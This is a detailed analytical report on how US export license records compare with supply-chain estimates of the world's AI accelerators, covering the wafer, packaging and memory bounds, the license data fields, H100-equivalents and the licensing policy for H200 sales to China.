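# Checking US export license records against supply-chain estimates of the world's AI chips

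## How AI accelerators are made, licensed and counted

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip built for the arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best-known kinds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Nobody publishes a count, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) derives most of the estimate from company revenue, reported prices and analysts' figures.

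The US government has firmer information about one part of the total, the accelerators exported under license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export licenses, holds a file on each licensed export, with the application, the approval and any later reports of shipment. An official could add up the accelerators in those files, but calculating their share of the world's accelerators also requires the world total, which has to come from factories, company accounts and customs data.

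Enforcement agencies want the fraction so they can see how much of the world's supply is missing from their files, because those files would hold no trace of the missing chips if they were smuggled. People who design agreements to limit AI development want it because nobody can verify a limit on computing power without knowing how many chips are unaccounted for.

### From wafer to data center

Epoch AI estimates in its study of chip components that the B300 made up 63% of Nvidia's AI chip sales by unit at the end of 2025. Nvidia designs the chip and hires other firms to make it. It named most of them in the annual report (Form 10-K) it filed in February 2026.

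Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do an accelerator's computing. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them on 300 mm wafers, and Nvidia also buys some wafers from Samsung. Nvidia's B300 accelerator needs two dies. Testing and cutting a wafer takes one to four weeks. The dies then go through chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), TSMC's advanced packaging process, which places them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Each B300 needs 288 GB of this memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Packaging can't start until the memory is on hand. Some packages fail at this stage, and the dies and memory inside them become scrap.

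Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products. Most chips of the B300's generation end up in racks of 72. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, so the company it invoices is often not the one whose data center houses the chips.

Any comparison of factory output with sales has to allow for production time. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging uses the memory about eight weeks before the sale. On those assumptions, two-thirds of the packaging and memory for one quarter's sales belongs to the previous quarter.

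Whether a B300 needs a US export license depends on where it is going, who is buying it and how powerful it is. US rules apply even when the chip ships from Asia to a customer without passing through the United States. Under the rules Nvidia described in February 2026, a B300 needs a license if it is going to China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam. It doesn't need one if it is going to Texas, or to Germany unless the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. In January 2025 the government published a rule that would have required licenses for such chips worldwide. BIS would then have had records on far more of the world's supply, but four months later the government announced that it would rescind the rule.

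US controls can also require a license earlier in the supply chain, for logic dies and HBM, since a Chinese firm could use them to build its own accelerators. Nvidia's February 2026 license for the H200, an older chip, requires the chips to pass a US inspection before they go to the Chinese buyer. Entering the United States exposes them to a 25% tariff.

### The smallest-input rule

AI accelerators are easier to count from their inputs than most manufactured goods, whose makers can substitute one material for another and whose materials have many other uses. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of supply-chain concentration, the economist Akimitsu (2026) puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90% and finds that three firms hold the entire HBM market. Akimitsu notes that a maker that cannot get one of these inputs cannot make the product at any price. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*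 (2026) confirms that missing components have delayed sales of otherwise finished products.

Each chip uses a more or less known amount of each input. Output therefore cannot exceed the smallest number of chips that any one input allows:

output ≤ min over i of (supply of input i ÷ amount of i per good chip)

The number of good chips depends on yield, the fraction of dies or packages that work. In Epoch AI's formulas, one good chip takes 1 ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield) of a logic wafer and 1 ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield) of a CoWoS wafer. The memory required is the chip's memory capacity divided by the packaging yield, because failed packages use up memory too.

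In an invented example, a chip has one logic die and 100 GB of memory. A logic wafer holds 60 dies, of which 70% work, and a CoWoS wafer holds 15 packages, of which 95% work.

| Input | Supply in a year | Amount per good chip | Most chips possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 10,000 | 1/39.9 wafer | 399,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 20,000 | 1/14.25 wafer | 285,000 |
| HBM | 24 million GB | 105.3 GB | 228,000 |

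Output cannot exceed 228,000, the limit set by memory, so doubling the supply of logic wafers would not increase it. If the packaging yield were 90% instead of 95%, all three limits would fall, and the memory limit would be 216,000.

In real supply chains, some inputs set much tighter limits on accelerator output than others. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025 and about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic wafers. Phones and PCs took much of the rest of the wafers. A limit based on logic wafers alone is therefore nearly useless, because if all of them had gone into accelerators, output would have been about ten times what the four designers made. The same calculation gives a limit only about 15% above their output for CoWoS and about 11% above it for HBM.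 A separate Epoch AI calculation, which dates logic dies 16 weeks before shipment instead of ten, finds a similar contrast, with shares above 90% for HBM and CoWoS and about 12% for logic.

Those percentages depend on Epoch AI's own estimates of chip sales, which it converts into wafers and memory and then compares with supply, so they are not independent evidence of how many chips exist. If the sales estimates were badly wrong, the converted figures should conflict with what the factories could supply, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this kind of cross-check among the uses of the data. The documentation also lists a use in export policy. Anyone who wants to export H200s to China under the recent licensing policy must show that the sale will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers, and converting the chips into wafers and memory is one way to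 test that.

Applying the rule also requires knowing which chips the makers are building and when they got the inputs. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, an H200 has 141 GB and a B300 has 288 GB, so a given quantity of HBM is enough for 3.6 times as many H100s as B300s. "Supply" also has to include whatever makers saved from earlier periods. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before US controls on such sales took effect. A limit on China's 2025 output calculated without those stacks would be too low.

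### Where every chip belongs

Once there is a total, each accelerator in it has to go somewhere. The stock, meaning all the accelerators that exist at a given date, divides into five parts:

stock = U + L + N + X + D

- U is chips in the United States.
- L is chips exported under a US license.
- N is chips exported, from the US or from Asian factories, that needed no license.
- X is chips outside US jurisdiction, chiefly those that Chinese firms design and make.
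- D is diverted chips, which reached a buyer or country that the export rules forbid.

The licensed share is L ÷ stock.

The sum is correct only if each chip is counted once. Suppose a distributor sends a server to a country where no license is required, and someone then smuggles it into China. Its chips belong in D and must be removed from N. A chip that was exported under a license and diverted afterwards is best left in L, since BIS has a record of it, but D then understates diversion by the number of such chips.

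X includes Huawei's finished Ascend accelerators, even when some of their parts came from firms that US rules cover. Ascends made up about 6% of the chips shipped in 2025 and come from a manufacturing chain separate from Nvidia's. But You and colleagues note that Huawei relied on logic dies from TSMC and on imported HBM until the US tightened its controls. A count based on TSMC's packaging misses Ascends, so an estimate of the world stock has to add Chinese production separately.

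U is by far the largest part. Customs records and production data suggest that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's running list of findings. If that is right, L, N, X and D together make up little more than a quarter of that capacity, and the licensed share must be smaller.

Nobody records D. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. D could be calculated as stock − U − L − N − X, but the result would include any errors in the total and the other four parts. Epoch AI has the same problem with its component data, where it labels all supply not used by the four designers it tracks as "Other". It warns that "Other" may reflect designers it does not track, idle capacity, stockpiles held by partners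 or errors in its own model.

### Bounds and central estimates

The true number of chips lies between the lower and upper bounds, and a central estimate is the best single guess within that range. Factory inputs tend to yield upper bounds, while counts of chips actually observed tend to yield lower bounds. For instance, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats a tally of verified Chinese computing systems as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

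You and your colleagues used both kinds of evidence to estimate the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Satellite images and company statements pointed to about 1.3 million at two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, by January 2026. This is a lower limit on the world total because Amazon also runs Trainium2 elsewhere. For an upper limit, you used Amazon's reported revenue growth, which implied that the two campuses held more than half of the chips it rents out. Morgan Stanley had also used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be made in 2025. You estimated a total of 2 to 3 million, with a central estimate of 2.5 million.

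Their central figures include about 2 million of those chips for 2025 alone, over 40% above the top of Morgan Stanley's range. This is consistent with the smallest-input rule, because Morgan Stanley had only forecast how much packaging Amazon would get, and an output estimate based on that forecast can turn out too low. The rule gives an upper bound on the chips only when the input figure is itself an upper bound.

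It is a similar mistake to treat a 95th percentile as a maximum. For Nvidia's A100 in the first quarter of 2022, Epoch AI's sales data has a median of 147,645 units, a 5th percentile of 113,423 and a 95th percentile of 191,482. The model therefore gives a 5% chance that the true number is above 191,482, and that probability depends on the price ranges used as inputs.

The highest possible licensed share is the largest L divided by the smallest stock, and the lowest is the smallest L divided by the largest stock. L is a range because a license sets an authorized quantity, and the exporter may ship less. When Nvidia filed its annual report, it had a license for small amounts of H200s but no revenue from it. With invented figures of 100,000 to 300,000 licensed chips and a stock of 18 to 24 million, the share ranges from 0.4% to 1.7%, a fourfold spread that comes mostly from the uncertainty in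 L.

### Chips and H100-equivalents

Chip counts depend on whether each package or each die inside it counts as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive announced in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B300. He counted the two dies in each package separately, so the usual count, by package, would be 3 million.

A bare count also gives old and new chips equal weight. The H100-equivalent (H100e) corrects for this by measuring each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations relative to that of Nvidia's H100. An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e and a Trainium2 as about two-thirds. Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip.

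The licensed share can change substantially depending on whether chips are counted individually or in H100 equivalents (H100e). If the world had 1,000 accelerators, 900 of them H100s in the United States and 100 of them A100s exported under license, the licensed share would be 10% by count. Each A100 is worth 0.32 H100e, so the share in H100e would be 32 ÷ 932, or 3.4%. If the licensed chips were instead newer ones worth 2.5 H100e each, the share would still be 10% by count but 22% in H100e. Gaps of this size exist in the real stock. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 17% of the 20 million accelerators shipped by then, and estimates that they provide roughly 40% of the world's computing capacity.

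H100e doesn't account for memory, so an H200 rates about the same as an H100 despite having 76% more. It also leaves out the links between chips. Both matter a great deal for running AI models, as opposed to training them. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The peak rate of some chips is also uncertain. Published 16-bit figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant. You and colleagues found no published 8-bit figure for the newer 910C, so they assumed it was double the 16-bit one.

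## What US export license records show, and which sales they leave out

An exporter starts a license record by filing an application through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. The application describes the goods, gives the quantity the exporter wants to ship and the price, and names the companies that will receive and use them. BIS and other agencies then approve the application, deny it or return it without action. An approved application contains nearly everything an official would need to count the chips in that sale, though some fields are much more reliable than others.

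| Field | What it contains | Problem for a count |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Model and export classification, sometimes with performance figures | May be a chip, a server or a rack |
| Quantity | The most units the exporter may ship | Shipments may be smaller |
| Value | The expected price of the sale | An estimate from before the sale |
| Ultimate consignee | The company that receives the goods abroad | May not be the company that uses them |
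| End user | The company that will use the goods | May rent them to others |
| Validity | The period in which the exporter may ship, normally four years | Shipments may come years after the approval |
| Shipment reports | Later filings on what left | Fullest for goods that leave from US soil |

The number of chips a license covers depends on both its quantity and its item field. A license for 100 units covers 100 accelerators if the item is a single chip, 800 if it is an eight-chip H200 server, and 7,200 if it is one of the 72-chip racks common in the B300's generation.

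Shipment reports are the best evidence of L, the number of chips exported under license, but their quality depends on the route the chips take. When licensed goods leave the United States, the exporter files a declaration in the government's Automated Export System and cites the license number, so an official can subtract each shipment from the authorized quantity. The exporter files no declaration for a chip that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to Riyadh, because the chip never passes through the United States. For those sales, BIS depends on whatever reports the license requires.

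### Authorized and shipped quantities

An exporter may ship less than its license allows but not more, so the sum of authorized quantities is an upper limit on licensed exports. This limit can be well above the actual number. Exporters have a reason to request more than they expect to sell, since running out means applying again, and two suppliers competing for one order may each get a license for all of it. If each is licensed to ship 10,000 chips, but the buyer takes 7,000 from one and none from the other, the files show 20,000 authorized chips, while the correct figure for L is 7,000.

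BIS has warned against treating license totals as trade. In July 2024 it released figures on applications that involved Chinese companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a license to receive many US goods. It had approved 2,641 of 3,934 such applications between 2018 and 2023, with a combined value of about $335 billion. But according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024), BIS cautioned that the values are "good faith estimates" that exporters supply when they apply, and that "a substantial number of licenses are not fully utilized." The approved goods also included exercise machines and office furniture. Dividing $335 billion by the price of a chip would therefore not show how many chips were sold.

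### Who needs a license in late 2026

The current requirements took effect on November 19, 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). For data centers, the need for a license now also depends on who uses the chips from a distance. For a chip such as the B300 the main cases are these:

| Buyer | License needed? | Since |
|---|---|---|
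| Any company, for use in the United States | No | n/a |
| Company in China, including Hong Kong | Yes | October 2022 |
| Company in Saudi Arabia, the UAE or Vietnam | Yes | October 2023 |
| Company in Germany with a Chinese parent | Yes | October 2023 |
| Company in Germany with a German or US parent | No | n/a |
| Company in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Yes, unless US-owned | November 19, 2026 |
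| Data center abroad that supplies large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies | Yes | November 19, 2026 |

BIS added the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with a US parent can still receive chips in those countries without a license if the exporter reports to BIS. The license files won't include those reports, so a count of US-tracked chips would have to add them separately.

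The data center requirement has a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. TPP is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, counted across a single data center or several that operate as one. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, is exempt.

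The entry for Chinese-owned companies abroad has been in dispute. In May 2025 the government announced that it would drop that January's worldwide licensing rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described a possible gap in which foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms could have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license. On May 31, 2026 BIS confirmed that such sales needed one, and Trump administration officials disputed that a gap had ever existed. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS's position was that the older requirements had stayed in force throughout. Any unlicensed chips that reached those subsidiaries would be missing from the license files either way, but they belong in D, with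 the diverted chips, if BIS is right, and in N, the exports that needed no license, if its critics are right.

Miller & Chevalier note that a July 2026 rule gave the UAE more favorable treatment. If the rule exempts some accelerators from licensing, BIS will have fewer records of chips in the UAE, where its records used to be good.

### Sales that leave no license record

The license files omit chips for US data centers and exports to countries and buyers that need no license. Until November 19, 2026, those exports included most sales to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries that BIS has just added to the license requirement. The new requirement does not create records for chips already there.

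The data center rule also applies to operators that were already supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies. They have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Their applications may describe thousands of chips that left the factory without a license. Someone counting licensed chips could mistakenly remove these from N, but they should stay in it because the new license covers what the data center does with them now, not their export.

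Before this rule, a Chinese company could rent accelerators in Malaysia without appearing in any license file, because BIS did not consider providing computing capacity over a network to be an export. BIS reached that conclusion in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Such rentals don't distort a count of chips by location, but they make licensed exports to China a poor measure of how much computing Chinese companies use.

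Some of the chips that did go to China also needed no license at the time. Nvidia repeatedly designed products to fall just below the limits then in force, and BIS repeatedly lowered the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), written for members of Congress, traces the sequence:

| Chip | Sold to China without a license | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
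| A100 | Until autumn 2022 | First controls on AI chips, October 2022 |
| A800 and H800 | From late 2022 to October 2023 | Tighter performance limits |
| H20 | From its launch after November 2023 to April 2025 | A license requirement for the H20 |

A buyer on the Entity List would have needed a license even then. For everyone else, these sales were ordinary exports.

The H800 matters most when chips are counted in H100-equivalents (H100e). Nvidia made it by slowing the H100's chip-to-chip links to 400 gigabytes per second without changing the 8-bit computing rate, so each H800 counts as one H100e. H800s sold legally before October 2023 appear in the license files only if the buyer was on the Entity List. The H20 is much weaker, at about 0.15 H100e.

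A model name also isn't enough to sort chips into categories. In August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 to China, so an H20 that Nvidia shipped under that approval belongs in L, even though an identical one shipped in 2024 belongs in N. Chinese buyers had a reason to stock up while they could. The Congressional Research Service notes that a condition China's competition authority imposed on Nvidia in 2020 requires it to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs.

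### What an H200 exporter has to disclose

On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would deny applications to sell certain accelerators to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X. The B300 exceeds both limits. The TPP limit is equivalent to about 1.33 H100s per chip.

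The applicant must tell BIS how many units of the product it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. It must certify that the exports won't delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips or use up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. It must also describe the buyer's security and list any intended remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places.

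The rule caps exports at half of US shipments, but its text gives two versions of the cap. The introduction compares shipments to China and Macau with shipments of the same product to US customers. The binding text compares total TPP instead, and counts US shipments from the day the product first went on sale there until the date of the application. For a single model the choice of unit makes no difference, because every chip has the same TPP and it cancels out:

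(chips to China × TPP per chip) ÷ (US chips × TPP per chip) = chips to China ÷ US chips ≤ 0.5

The cap on H200 shipments to China is based on all the H200s Nvidia has shipped to US customers since launch. In the current year, Nvidia could therefore ship China more than half as many H200s as it ships to US customers without exceeding the cap.

An outsider can use the cap to calculate an exporter's minimum US shipments from its shipments to China. If a licensed exporter has complied with the cap and sent 50,000 H200s to China, it must have shipped at least 100,000 to US customers. China's share of the two countries' combined total can therefore be at most a third. A chip that Nvidia sells only in China would have an allowance of zero, so on a plain reading this policy rules out the H20.

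This is a rare case in which the manufacturer gives the government part of the denominator. BIS would get the H200's US shipments from the application and its shipments to China from export filings. To complete the world total, it would still need counts of the H200s sent to Europe, Japan and other places where exports need no license, and of any in warehouses. It would learn nothing about the B300, Nvidia's best-selling AI chip at the end of 2025, because that chip is too powerful for the policy. Google and Amazon have to disclose shipments only if they apply to sell qualifying chips to China.

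Even the H200 figure's accuracy depends on how well Nvidia knows its customers, since a server maker in California may install the chips in a data center abroad. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It expected the policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year, which is a manageable number.

### The detour through US customs

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier review for chips going to China applies only to exports from the United States. Applications to ship them to China directly from another country still face a presumption of denial, so in practice the chips have to go from Taiwan to the United States first.

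An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they are exported. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It confirms the chips' computing performance, memory and connection speeds, and the exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS before the chips leave. Every shipment needs this review, but the laboratory may test a representative sample, so the certificate is good evidence that a shipment contained H200s and weaker evidence of how many.

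The chips also incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States. The government had earlier tried to take a share of sales directly, approving H20 and MI308 sales in August 2025 in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out two possible legal obstacles to that arrangement: the Constitution's ban on taxing exports and a law that forbids BIS from charging for licenses. A tariff appears to avoid both because it is a tax on imports.

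For counting chips, the tariff matters mainly because it adds a customs record. Each consignment produces an import declaration with a value, a tariff payment, a laboratory certificate and an export declaration. A $25 million tariff payment means the declared value was $100 million, which officials can compare with the value and quantity on the export declaration. US files don't contain these additional records for chips shipped under license from Taiwan to the Gulf.

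### Approvals and deliveries that are public

BIS does not publish individual licenses, so outsiders rely on company statements and news reports. These show who received permission more reliably than how many chips arrived. A former senior Commerce Department official quoted in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* described the license requirements for Saudi Arabia and the UAE as case-by-case and confidential.

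More is known about H200 sales to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In the quarter ending October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why.

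Converting that $2.4 billion into a number of chips requires a price per chip, which Nvidia hasn't disclosed. On October 21 a Chinese university's procurement notice listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or about $62,500 at 7 yuan to the dollar, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Nvidia probably received much less per chip, because a university's price includes taxes and resellers' margins, and the market was tight. One quote for an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year. The table uses an assumed price to Nvidia of 40% to 100% of what the university paid, and counts each H200 as one H100e.

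| Share of the university's price that Nvidia received | Price per chip | H200s for $2.4 billion | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $62,500 | 38,400 | 38,400 |
| 60% | $37,500 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 40% | $25,000 | 96,000 | 96,000 |

The range is wide, but a separate Reuters report is consistent with it. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If each buyer received that many, four companies would have 40,000 chips in total, and all ten approved buyers would have 100,000. The comparison is rough because "recent months" may not match Nvidia's quarter.

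The H100e column could also be too high. Kress referred to Hopper products in general, which could include H20s left over from the 2025 approvals. Each H20 would add only 0.15 H100e. If the revenue also included servers or networking equipment, it would represent fewer chips.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing to allow large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any of those chips that left the United States under license are already exports in BIS's files, even though no mainland buyer has them. The $2.4 billion can't cover all of them, because that would put the price at $4,000 each. The rest could be earlier sales or stock that Nvidia has yet to sell. The difference has a large effect on L, and Nvidia's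 revenue alone isn't enough to tell which they are.

Even at their peak, licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

### How current the files are

BIS has processed licenses more slowly since early 2025. Officials suspended processing for a period that included March 2025, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The number of licenses BIS processed fell by about a quarter in 2025, which another person familiar with the agency attributed partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications. Semiconductor Industry Association members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to export to allies such as Japan and Canada. The average for all BIS applications in fiscal 2023 was 38 days.

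A licensing delay makes chips appear in the export count later but doesn't remove them from it, because an exporter that obeys the law can't ship until the license arrives. Chips that TSMC finished in spring may become licensed exports only in autumn, so an analyst who compares production with licensed exports in the same quarter will find a shortfall that smuggling didn't cause.

Staff losses are more likely to affect accuracy. BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a 19% drop, and at least 15 licensing officers had left. It planned to hire 100 people by July 2026, although most of its new funding was for enforcement. Checking an exporter's US shipment figures or reconciling a license with later deliveries takes time from staff who also have a backlog of applications.

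The public sees even less. When Transport Topics ran its story in 2026, BIS's latest annual report still covered fiscal 2023, which ended more than two years before Nvidia received its first H200 license for China. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications for goods of every kind and approved 85% of them.

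## Estimating output from foundry wafers

One way to estimate the world total of AI chips is to start from logic wafers. TSMC makes nearly all the logic wafers for the leading accelerators designed outside China. It doesn't publish how many wafers it ships on each process node (a generation of manufacturing technology), but it does publish each node's share of its wafer revenue. Dividing a node's revenue by the price of its wafers gives an estimate of the number shipped.

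Nodes have labels in nanometers, and newer nodes have smaller numbers. The leading accelerators of 2025 use two families of nodes. Nvidia's B200 and B300 use the 5 nm family, which includes the processes TSMC markets as 4 nm. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 use the 3 nm family.

### From revenue to wafers

The calculation for each family is:

world wafers = TSMC's wafer revenue from the family ÷ price per wafer ÷ TSMC's share of world capacity

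TSMC's prices are confidential and differ between customers, so Epoch AI uses ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Process | Central price | Low to high |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | $17,500 | $16,000 to $19,000 |
| 4 nm | $18,500 | $16,000 to $20,000 |
| 3 nm | $20,000 | $17,000 to $22,000 |

The calculation uses 85%, 90% and 95% for TSMC's share of world capacity at 5 nm and below. The central figure, 90%, is a common estimate among analysts, but it may also include 7 nm capacity.

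In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's revenue was $33.7 billion, and the 3 nm family earned 28% of wafer revenue, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wafer revenue is smaller than total revenue because TSMC also sells packaging and other services. Epoch AI's figure for 3 nm revenue is $8.01 billion, which implies that wafers earned about 85% of the total. At $20,000 per wafer, $8.01 billion corresponds to about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC makes 90% of the world's 3 nm wafers, the world total is about 445,000. Applying the 28% to TSMC's total revenue would overestimate the number of wafers by about 18%.

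Epoch AI's central estimates for the four quarters of 2025 add up as follows:

| Family | TSMC wafer revenue | TSMC wafers | World wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | $25.55 billion | 1.28 million | 1.42 million |
| 5 nm | $37.96 billion | 2.17 million | 2.41 million |
| Both | $63.51 billion | 3.45 million | 3.83 million |

The world total would be 3.3 million with the highest prices and the highest TSMC share, and 4.6 million with the lowest of each. Either extreme is unlikely, since every input would have to be extreme at once, but the central prices are also uncertain. Epoch AI uses about $19,000 for a 3 nm wafer in its estimates of chip production costs, and that price alone would raise the 3 nm count by 5%.

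Dividing by TSMC's share adds about 380,000 wafers from other foundries. These wafers belong in a world total, but including them needlessly raises the upper limit on accelerators known to come from TSMC. Neither column includes Huawei's Ascend chips, because they use older 7 nm technology.

### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators that a supply of wafers could produce is:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

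The B200 is a convenient example because Epoch AI has published the inputs. The chip has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each, nearly the largest that TSMC's machines can print. The B300 has the same two-die design on the same process, so the estimate for it should be similar.

Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives too many dies, because rectangles don't fill a circle. A standard approximation subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge:

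dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here A is the area of a die and d is the usable diameter of the wafer. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm is unusable, so d is 294 mm. The first term is then 84.9 and the second is 23.1, leaving about 62 dies.

Many of those dies don't work. A single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one, so yield falls with die size. Epoch AI puts the B200's die yield between 40% and 70%, with 60% most likely, and its packaging yield between 65% and 95%. The central case below uses a packaging yield of 80%, the middle of that range.

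| Case | Die yield | Packaging yield | B200s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 65% | 8.1 |
| Central | 60% | 80% | 14.9 |
| High | 70% | 95% | 20.6 |

The result varies by a factor of 2.5 even when the wafer count is correct. Packaging yields improved during 2025, so the low case is probably too pessimistic for recent chips.

If TSMC had used all of its 5 nm wafers in 2025 to make B200s, it would have made 32 million in the central case. The five largest designers had only ever shipped roughly 20 million accelerators.

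### Checking the wafer count

Epoch AI found that its estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments were 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm.

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference | Price that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
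| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI suggests that the difference may come from its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer. The average price changes with the mix of customers and of 3 nm variants, and if TSMC charged more, the same revenue would represent fewer wafers. The last column divides Epoch AI's revenue figures by SemiAnalysis's wafer counts to give the average price needed to explain the difference. In two quarters it is slightly above Epoch AI's 95th percentile of $22,000, so price can account for the whole difference only if Epoch AI's price range is a little too low.

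The two estimates still agree well for a figure that TSMC does not publish. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if SemiAnalysis's model also started from TSMC's revenue. The comparison also covers only the 3 nm family, while most of Nvidia's 2025 output was made on 5 nm processes.

Reports of factory capacity provide another check on the revenue method. TSMC had raised its 3 nm capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026, or 480,000 to 525,000 for the quarter, according to supply-chain sources in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). For the same quarter, TSMC (2026) attributed 30% of wafer revenue to 3 nm. Total revenue was about $40.2 billion. If wafers again made up 85% of it, the revenue method gives 513,000 wafers, which is inside the reported range. Capacity can stand in for output here only because the production lines were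 full.

The estimate for the next quarter depends heavily on the wafer price. 黃 (2026) reports in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* that TSMC's revenue rose to $46.7 billion and the 3 nm share to 33%. At $20,000 a wafer, that implies 655,000 wafers, a 28% increase in three months. But TechNode had also reported that TSMC planned to raise 3 nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. At $23,000 a wafer, the count is 570,000, an 11% increase, which is more plausible because TSMC was short of factory space.

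### How phones could hide accelerators in 2025

In 2025, the four largest US designers used roughly 380,000 wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm, a tenth of the world's total. Epoch AI's other figure, 12%, gives nearly the same number of wafers because it is based on a smaller supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million.

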